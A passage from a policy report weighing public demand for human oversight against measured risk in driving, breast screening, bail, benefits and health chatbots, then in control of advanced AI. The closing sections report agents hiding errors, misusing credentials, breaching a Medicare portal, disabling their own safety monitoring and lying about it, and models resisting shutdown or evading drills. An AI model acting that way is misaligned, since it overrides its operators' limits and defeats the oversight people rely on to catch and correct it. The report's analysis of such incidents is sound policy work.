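How much a department can do about this depends on the decision. A lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses to get the information, but a court can hardly release people it considers dangerous to see what they do. Aged-care assessments are easier to check, because a person's needs can still be assessed after they are given a low funding level. A panel of clinicians could visit a random sample of clients without seeing any earlier result, and the department could then compare the panel's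 findings with the algorithm's result and with the result after an assessor's review. The panel will make mistakes too, so two panels should assess some of the same clients to show how often experts disagree.

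## Comparing demand with measured risk in four fields

Most people want a human in control of driving, diagnosis, bail and benefits, but what the human adds varies greatly by field. Replacing the best-documented driverless cars with human drivers would cause many more injuries on city streets. In breast screening, radiologists find a few cancers that AI would miss. Most judges in one large American city made worse bail decisions when they overrode an algorithm. In the two best-known benefits scandals, the harm came mainly from bad rules that officials and courts were slow to correct.

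### Driverless cars on city streets

According to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), 65% of Americans think a car driven by an average person is safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% think the opposite. When asked about their own driving, 72% said they were safer and 8% said the driverless car was. In the same survey, 51% opposed driverless taxis in their own town and 31% supported them.

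Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* reports that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one. Of those who had done so, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. The ride may have reassured them, or they may have been comfortable already. Living near driverless taxis doesn't seem to be enough to reassure people. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a poll of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where the driverless taxi company Waymo operates. Most respondents doubted that driverless taxis were safe, and only 5% had recently used one.

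The demand is at least as strong in Britain. YouGov found that 85% of British adults would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one if the price and convenience were the same. Londoners oppose robotaxis by 42% to 29%, according to the Greater London Authority. But YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports that most Londoners would be comfortable on a self-driving train, especially with a member of staff on board. They may want staff on a train more for help in an emergency than for driving.

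Waymo publishes the most detailed crash data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. The table compares Waymo's crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
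| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human rates exclude freeways and give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. The first human rate also includes an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that estimate, that rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

These are a company's figures about its own product, so outside checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American insurers, carried out the most thorough one. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), uses the reports that companies must file with the federal government to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, or about 1.3 per million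 miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area. If Waymo's cars spend more of their time on busy central streets, that comparison makes them look worse than they are.

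For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist read reports of 78 later Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period, which would put the rate below 0.8 such crashes per million miles, in line with the company's figures. This check is only partly independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo and the companies write the crash reports.

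### Three objections to the crash figures

Driverless cars often carry nobody who could get hurt, which could explain some of the drop in injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, among the more severe crashes of driverless vehicles, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty vehicle and 44% of those with a passenger, compared with 66% for human drivers. Empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity. However, airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, and an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the car.

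Another is that the human rates include drunk drivers and people in old cars, while a robotaxi passenger might otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver and good brakes. Waymo cites a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its injury claims were 92% lower than those of drivers overall and 90% lower than those of people driving recent models. The age of the car therefore explains little of the difference. There are no comparable public data on professional drivers. A report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026), a transport writer, says this is wrong. Waymo's figures imply about three such crashes in 271 million miles, so the claim is true only if the for-hire fleet has fewer than about one per 100 million miles.

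The third objection, that the evidence covers only Waymo, is the hardest to answer, because Waymo's competitors don't publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates. People who told YouGov that a human is safer than "a driverless car" are probably wrong about Waymo on city streets, but nobody can show that they are wrong about other companies' cars.

### Putting a human on board

The comparison so far has been between software alone and a human alone, but some politicians want both. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that four members of the Minneapolis city council proposed in September 2026 that every self-driving car carry a licensed driver as a paid "safety monitor" with immediate access to the controls. Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban".

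Nobody outside Waymo can say how much a human monitor would help. A human was supervising in 25 of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS considered serious enough to report to the police, but Waymo doesn't publish its supervised mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for supervised driving.

Waymo's driverless cars had about 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles. A human monitor could therefore prevent at most 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Having a human drive instead of the software would add about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles.

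A real monitor would prevent far fewer than 180. About half of the injury crashes were rear-end crashes, and Jang found that in such crashes the self-driving vehicle is hit about eight times as often as it hits another vehicle. A monitor can do little when the driver behind fails to brake. The monitor can also be hurt, sometimes in a car that would otherwise have been empty.

Monitors would also be expensive. If a monitor earns $15 an hour and the car averages 15 miles an hour, each mile costs a dollar in wages. At that rate, over 271 million miles, even perfect monitors would cost about $1.5 million for each injury crash prevented.

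Watching a car drive itself is also hard to do well. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising partly automated cars can wear down drivers' attention and that many trust the technology too much. The self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety operator behind the wheel, and federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

Some of the demand for human drivers is about protecting jobs, a concern that a lower crash rate doesn't address. The Minneapolis council members also want to protect the jobs of gig workers, and in the YouGov survey, 59% named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share as named technical malfunctions. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* that, after a union representing more than 70,000 drivers objected, the governor's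 office dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless taxis.

### Freeways, deaths and single incidents

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on the same day, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. There were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, as it had in May after similar incidents.

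The regulator's decision is consistent with Waymo's excellent safety record, which covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. A crash rate also leaves out cars that enter a construction zone without hitting anyone. When three cars make the same mistake on one day, after a correction that should have fixed it, the rest of the fleet of about 4,000 probably has the same fault. The ban left the city service running, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This puts a human where the evidence on the software is weakest, which fits the risk better than a monitor in every car would.

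The data also can't show whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over 271 million miles, but an equally dangerous fleet would still have a 7% chance of having none. Researchers would need around 2.6 billion miles to have a good chance of detecting that a fleet had halved the rate. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software, so the older miles were driven by a somewhat different system.

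Single crashes have had more influence than any of these rates. Teoh and colleagues write that two were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down whole programs. One was the Uber crash. In the other, in San Francisco in 2023, a car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. Federal investigators are now examining a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. Such a crash, like other errors that make the news, is weak evidence of the overall rate.

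So the public's preference for a human driver over Waymo's software on city streets conflicts with the measured risk. Demanding human supervision is easier to defend on freeways, or for companies that don't publish their mileage, until better data are available.

### Reading mammograms

In diagnosis, people mostly want a doctor and AI together. In the Quinnipiac poll on medical scans described earlier, 81% chose both. Breast screening is the best place to test that preference, because programs screen huge numbers of women and later learn about many of the cancers they missed.

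In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which AI first scored each mammogram's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks in view. Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), and Gommers and colleagues reported those that appeared between screenings (*The Lancet*, 2026).

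| Per 1,000 women | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| False alarms | 14 | 15 |

The number of cancers that appeared between screenings is a better measure of harm than the number found by screening, because some of the cancers that screening finds would never have made the woman ill. Fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that AI spares women a late diagnosis. It shows that the new procedure was not worse by more than a set margin, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

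The trial can't show what the radiologist adds to the AI, since a radiologist read every image in both groups. An earlier Swedish study comes closer. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of the same 55,581 women. The two radiologists together found 250 cancers, the AI alone 246, and one radiologist with the AI 261. Adding the radiologist to the AI therefore found 15 more cancers, or about 27 per 100,000 women. (Even the "AI alone" had some human help, because radiologists discussed the suspicious images before recalling anyone.)

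German data suggest a smaller contribution. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covered 463,094 women, about 261,000 of whom had radiologists who used AI. When a radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the AI strongly disagreed, the software asked for a second look, which led radiologists to find 204 cancers. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose images the AI had labelled normal, and found 20 cancers. That is about 8 extra cancers per 100,000 women whose radiologists used AI, with more than 90 recalls for each cancer found.

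The German figure may understate what an attentive radiologist could do, because the radiologists could see the AI's "normal" label and some may have looked less closely as a result. They also chose when to use the AI, so the study wasn't a randomized trial. Still, both studies suggest that the radiologist prevents some harm, though not a great deal. That supports the public's wish to have both a radiologist and AI more than it supports the 14% who would rely on the human alone.

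### Caring for a whole patient

When reading a mammogram, the human and the AI see the same image and answer a narrow question. A doctor treating a patient also has to find out what is wrong, weigh other illnesses and agree on a plan. Trials of AI for this wider work are smaller and mostly use written cases.

Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors written cases and asked how they would manage them. Doctors who could use GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 0.9 points higher than the doctors who could use it, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.0 points in GPT-4's favor to 7.2 points in the doctors' favor. The interval is wide enough that adding a doctor to GPT-4 could substantially raise or lower the score.

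Written cases also overstate the software's ability, because somebody has already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. In real clinics, researchers have tested AI mainly as an assistant. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. No patients saw the AI alone, and it would be hard to justify assigning them to it just for the sake of comparison.

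The demand for a doctor is therefore reasonable in whole-patient care, but mainly because nobody has tested the alternative. The systems in these trials are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the evidence on written cases will probably shift further toward the software, while who examines the patient remains an open question.

### Judges with risk scores

Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide parole unsupervised, and Bansak and Paulson's respondents preferred a human judge for pretrial release even when the algorithm performed as well as the judge. Courts' experience with risk scores gives less reason to expect the judge to prevent errors.

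*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes the most direct comparison, using bail decisions in a large American city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. As in the earlier comparison of lenient and strict judges, cases reached judges more or less at random, so each judge could be compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Among the judges who did worse, most overrides were no better than random ones.

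On average, the judges' discretion added errors, so the demand for a judge doesn't match the risk. But some judges evidently noticed something the algorithm missed. If a court could learn what they do differently, it might help other judges improve on the algorithm too. The judges in the Dane County trial also required unnecessary bail less often than the algorithm alone would have.

Disagreeing with an algorithm isn't always a mistake. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines Virginia, which gave judges risk scores for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

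This was partly because judges were lenient toward young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. A researcher who counts only new crimes will record that leniency as an error. But the judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame, and many voters would agree.

Judges' discretion can also widen racial differences. In 2011, Kentucky began recommending release without cash bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges were more likely to override this recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, child-welfare screeners' discretion narrowed the racial gap.

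For parole, researchers have mostly compared algorithms with boards that decide without them. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2024) estimates that New York's parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, while also eliminating racial disparities in release. The estimate depends on predicting how prisoners the board refused would have behaved if released. The researchers tested those predictions on refused prisoners who left later, when their sentences ended, but these people may have changed in the meantime.

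For both bail and parole, people demand a human decision-maker more strongly than the measured benefit justifies. The evidence is moderate in quality. It covers only crime and missed court dates, so it doesn't count against wanting a judge in order to have a hearing.

### Two benefits scandals

There are no comparable error rates for benefits systems, but two disasters show in detail how the harm happened. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared people's annual income, as reported to the tax office, with the income they had reported to the welfare agency. Because the agency paid benefits fortnightly, the software divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights.

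Suppose someone earned $26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits from January to June. The software would spread the $26,000 over the year and calculate that the person had earned $1,000 in each fortnight of unemployment. The agency demanded repayment unless the person could disprove this, often with payslips that were several years old. Michigan's averaged wage figures caused similar problems.

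A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Before the automated scheme, staff checked income discrepancies themselves, typically by contacting employers, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. The automated scheme could start that many in a week. At the old pace, the agency would have needed more than 20 years to reach 433,000 people. Manual checking had limited the damage because it was slow, an effect that comparing error rates would not reveal.

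But people higher up did exercise judgment. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, according to the royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023. Senior officials went ahead anyway. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The agency did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, where a defeat would have been public and binding, and kept demanding repayment until late 2019.

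Having a caseworker check every file would have prevented the unlawful debts in most cases if the caseworker had to obtain payslips before claiming a debt. If caseworkers had instead been instructed to apply the average, they would have produced the same debts more slowly.

Officials were involved throughout the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded repayments they could not make, and the government has since recognized roughly 40,000 as victims. Under the authority's reading of the law, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not document a small part of their own contribution had to repay the full amount.

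From 2013, an algorithm helped choose which applications to check. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the algorithm treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. An official then reviewed each application with a high score, but got no explanation of why the algorithm had picked it. The official could in principle clear an innocent family, but could not stop the algorithm from selecting foreign families more often. The all-or-nothing rule also made even a small paperwork mistake ruinous.

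Parents who appealed to a human judge often lost as well, because the highest administrative court upheld the rule until October 2019. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Nobody has measured how many of these wrongful demands a reviewer with real authority would have prevented. In both countries the main cause was a faulty rule, and appeals that should have exposed it had no effect for years. Automation greatly increased the harm in Australia, and the Dutch algorithm concentrated it on particular families. The public is right to want protection from such systems, and 73% of Americans support a right to a human when dealing with government. But a human without the power to depart from the rule would have protected very few people in either scandal.

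### Where demand is too weak

People can also accept too little human control, as when they ask a chatbot about a symptom and act on the answer without a clinician checking it. About a third of American adults use chatbots for health.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. A pharmacist would have asked what he wanted the bromide for. The man developed paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning.

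A randomized experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond one man's case. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. People using the same chatbots named one less than 34.5% of the time, and did no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally would. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

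The experiment doesn't show that chatbots made people worse off, and it used models from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions. It also had no group whose answers a clinician checked, so we don't know how much that check would help. But an excellent score on a written test doesn't guarantee good advice for a worried person. For symptoms that could be dangerous, people probably demand less human involvement than the risk warrants, at least when they could see a clinician in time.

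### The fields compared

The table sets the demand in each field beside the best available measure of what a human adds.

| Field | Demand for a human | Measured effect of the human | Quality of the evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving | 65% think an average driver is safer, 7% a driverless car | A human driver instead of Waymo adds about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles; a monitor prevents at most 0.67 | Good for Waymo's injury crashes; poor for deaths and other companies | Demand exceeds the benefit |
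| Freeway driving | Regulators barred driverless Waymo cars in California | Unknown | Poor: too few miles | Caution is reasonable |
| Breast screening | 81% want AI and a human to read scans | A radiologist adds roughly 8 to 27 detected cancers per 100,000 women | Good for radiologists with AI; moderate for AI alone | Demand roughly matches the benefit |
| Whole-patient care | Strong for a doctor | No reliable difference on written cases; unknown in clinics | Poor | Demand is reasonable but untested |
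| Bail and parole | Fewer than 10% would let AI decide parole alone | About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it on bail | Moderate for bail; weaker for parole | Demand exceeds the benefit for accuracy |
| Public benefits | 73% support a right to a human in government | Unknown; depends on the reviewer's powers | Detailed inquiries, but no error rates | The concern is justified, but a human alone is a weak remedy |
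| Health advice from chatbots | Weak in practice: about a third of adults use them | Unknown; users did no better with a chatbot than without | One large experiment with older models, and individual cases | Demand is probably too weak |

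## Judging demands when the risk cannot be counted

Researchers can estimate what a human driver or radiologist adds because people drive and read mammograms millions of times a year. Most Americans also want people to keep control of advanced AI as a whole, but no comparable record exists for judging that demand. An official can still find out what people mean by it and decide in advance which evidence should strengthen or weaken the case for it.

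### A different kind of control

People who want a human to decide their loan application care about who makes the final call in one case, while people who want humans to keep control of AI care about whether we can still understand, correct and shut down the systems we build. Meeting one demand doesn't meet the other. Australia's aged-care algorithm left assessors without an override, though nobody fears it will escape its operators. And a caseworker could decide every benefit claim by hand while an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into the department's network.

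In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, asked 2,140 adults how important various aims should be in the US government's approach to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that large majorities in both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called this "extremely" or "very" important. On the pace of development, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

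Respondents could call every aim important without giving anything up. They still distinguished between aims, since only about half gave the same rating to promoting innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China.

In a CBS News poll published the same month, most Americans worried about a more specific danger, that AI models "will act on their own to harm people" (*Will AI harm humans?*). They wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. People who ask for "human control" may mean protection from that danger, but they may also mean stricter regulation or keeping a human boss.

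### Why error rates don't settle it

Advanced AI has too short a record for us to estimate the error rates needed to calculate what human control adds. Suppose 100 systems each run for a year and none causes a disaster. If each had a 3% yearly risk and they failed independently, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no disasters. The clean record is therefore good evidence only against risks above roughly 3% a year, and even a much smaller risk would be intolerable if the disaster could kill thousands.

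The systems also keep changing, so last year's record may not apply to this year's model. They can become harder to supervise, too. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluation of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about potential misbehavior.

Some of the possible harms are irreversible. Michigan could re-examine its fraud findings and repay people, and in doing so it learned what had gone wrong. After a large enough disaster, there might be nobody to repay and no chance to apply what was learned.

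Finally, failures may be linked because many agents are copies of one model. If 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of a serious failure this year, the expected number of failures is 100, whether the agents fail separately or all share one flaw. But with a shared flaw, all 10,000 could fail in a day, which would overwhelm a staff that can handle 100 failures over a year.

### What the incidents show

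In September 2026, OpenAI began reporting its agents' misbehavior under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The first six reports concerned unreleased models in training and evaluation. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) reports that the misbehavior included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online.

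In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they occurred, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. By then the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June.

An AI agent breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

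Two other cases bear more directly on control. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

A single case is enough to disprove the claim that agents always stay within the limits their operators set. But 19 cases don't show how often agents cross those limits, because the published count depends on several things at once:

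published incidents = agent runs × rate of misbehavior × share noticed × share published

Suppose OpenAI noticed half of all incidents and published half of those it noticed. The 19 published cases would then imply 76 incidents. If those incidents came from a million runs, agents misbehaved 76 times per million runs, but if they came from a billion, the rate was a thousand times lower. The number of published cases could also rise because OpenAI searched harder or published more, even if its agents were behaving better.

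Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, collected 24 incidents from public sources for its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Twenty-one came from safety documents Anthropic published about its own models, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking companies by these numbers would penalize the one that disclosed the most.

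OpenAI has acknowledged that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting such behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep records such as activity logs and lists of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can work out what caused an incident. Investigators would also need the number of runs to estimate how often such incidents occur. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover these events.

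The delays in discovering misbehavior may matter more than the number of cases. However often agents misbehave, people can't correct one until they know what it has done, and in some of these cases the people affected didn't find out for months.

### What respondents have in mind

Some people have practical concerns about automation, although critics can argue that the public's demand is a reaction to films and headlines. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up *The Terminator* when he talked to the Associated Press about the AP-NORC poll, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

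Many voters seem to share his priorities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters, when made to choose, leaned toward worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers about how they feel about AI. They most often worried about weak regulation, job losses and misinformation. Only a few said, unprompted, that even AI's builders don't seem to be in control.

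Most people worry about AI acting on its own when a pollster names that danger, but few raise it themselves. So the 8 in 10 who want human control probably include many who are thinking mainly of jobs or regulation. A department can't assume they all support, for example, requiring companies to be able to shut down every agent.

People can also favor human control in general but accept AI in a particular use. Slingshot Strategies' respondents were skeptical about AI in war when asked in the abstract, but a plurality supported the US military's use of AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran. The question about Iran mentioned how much faster AI had made the work.

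Recent headlines don't explain much of the concern about speed, because it came before OpenAI's disclosures. In February 2026, 63% of adults already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September, after the first reports under the new framework. These polls show no surge in concern, though they aren't strictly comparable, since 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure" and AP-NORC's three answers don't include such a group.

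Party leaders' statements may have had more effect. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, the shares were 76% and 54%. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and Republicans may have followed him, although part of the change could come from comparing polls by two different pollsters.

Support for slowing AI was also strong in 2025. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% favored pausing work on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed this. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a pause, which may have encouraged them to agree. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds favored an immediate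 pause until developers prove their systems safe.

### How far the experts agree

Defenders of the demand can reply that many people who build AI want something similar. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, leaders of several of these companies called for a slowdown. The letter can't show what share of employees agree, because it lists only those who signed. Company leaders may benefit from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

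Surveys of experts avoid the first problem. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet similar shares of both groups, 56% of experts and 58% of the public, worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI. Experts can be far more hopeful about AI than the public and still want more control over it.

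Experts' estimates of the worst risks are less reliable than their precision suggests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. Other respondents estimated the chance of this happening because humans couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the difference in wording alone may have doubled the median estimate.

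The estimate also depends on which experts are asked. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues asked AI specialists and forecasters with excellent records on shorter-term questions for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the forecasters. Both surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, and nobody can check either group's record on an event that has never happened.

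The evidence partly supports each view. Many respondents have only a vague idea of what they want to control, and they worry more about job losses than rogue machines. But informed people don't reject their demand as a delusion. The public's agreement with experts adds little new evidence, however, if people are partly repeating what experts have said in the news rather than reaching their own conclusions.

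### Deciding without a probability

A precautionary rule lets a government act against a serious or irreversible harm before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. This suits the control of advanced AI because proof could come only when the disaster happens. AIPI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, argues that frontier models have already deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, and that failures that are manageable now could become intolerable once AI runs critical infrastructure.

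The strongest objection is that caution also harms people. AIPI also presents the opponents' argument that premature rules would sacrifice AI's benefits and cede ground to China. If caution delays a cure that AI would have found by five years, the patients who die in the meantime are an irreversible loss as well. Sunstein argued more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation, because every option carries some risk.

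The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It applies when nobody has reliable probabilities, when people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and when the other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept. Advanced AI fits the first condition well. The dispute is mostly about the second, because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what faster progress could bring.

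Expected-value reasoning instead multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability. A safeguard is worth its cost if:

reduction in the probability of disaster × harm of the disaster > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's economic output for a year. The safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.01 percentage points. Cutting the chance from 1% to 0.9% would be worth ten times the safeguard's cost, but cutting it only to 0.999% would be worth a tenth of the cost. The disaster and its initial probability are the same in both cases, so high stakes don't show that a safeguard helps, just as they don't show that a human reviewer does. A safeguard that drove development to less careful companies could even raise the risk.

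This method fails when the numbers are guesses and the harm is enormous. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Someone could justify almost any restriction by claiming that it lowers the risk by that much, and nobody could show that they were wrong.

The two methods disagree most about expensive measures such as a long pause. They tend to agree on measures that cost little, are easy to reverse and produce information, such as keeping logs of what agents do, reporting incidents promptly and practicing shutdowns.

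### What should change the demand

Another year without a disaster should reassure people only slightly. Suppose an official thinks control is equally likely to be weak, with a 10% yearly chance of disaster, or strong, with a 0.1% chance. After a year without a disaster, the official should lower the probability that control is weak from 50% to 47%.

Shutdown drills could provide much more evidence. Suppose staff fail to stop an agent in 30% of drills if control is weak and in 3% if it is strong. Starting from a 50% probability that control is weak, one failed drill would raise it to 91%, and ten successful drills in a row would instead lower it to about 4%. These figures assume that the drills are independent and that the agent behaves as it would in a real emergency. If agents can tell a drill from an emergency, successful drills are much weaker evidence of control.

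The demand for control should therefore grow if staff try to stop an agent and can't, if companies take longer to notice misbehavior, or if the same failure appears in several companies' models at once. It should also grow if models' written reasoning becomes even less revealing and developers find no other way to monitor them. It should weaken if outside auditors confirm that misbehavior per run is falling while agents take on harder tasks, and that companies are catching it within hours instead of months. A higher number of published incidents shouldn't change the demand until companies also publish how many runs they checked.

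## Deciding how much weight the demand deserves

The public may want a human reviewer who would add errors, as seems to be true of bail decisions in at least one large American city. Whether officials should provide one anyway is partly an ethical question, so more careful measurement won't settle it. Scholars argued about such conflicts over nuclear power and toxic waste long before governments used algorithms to decide cases. The right response depends on why people want a human reviewer. It may be to show them evidence if they are mistaken about error rates, or to give them a hearing if they want someone to listen to their case.

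### Experts or the public

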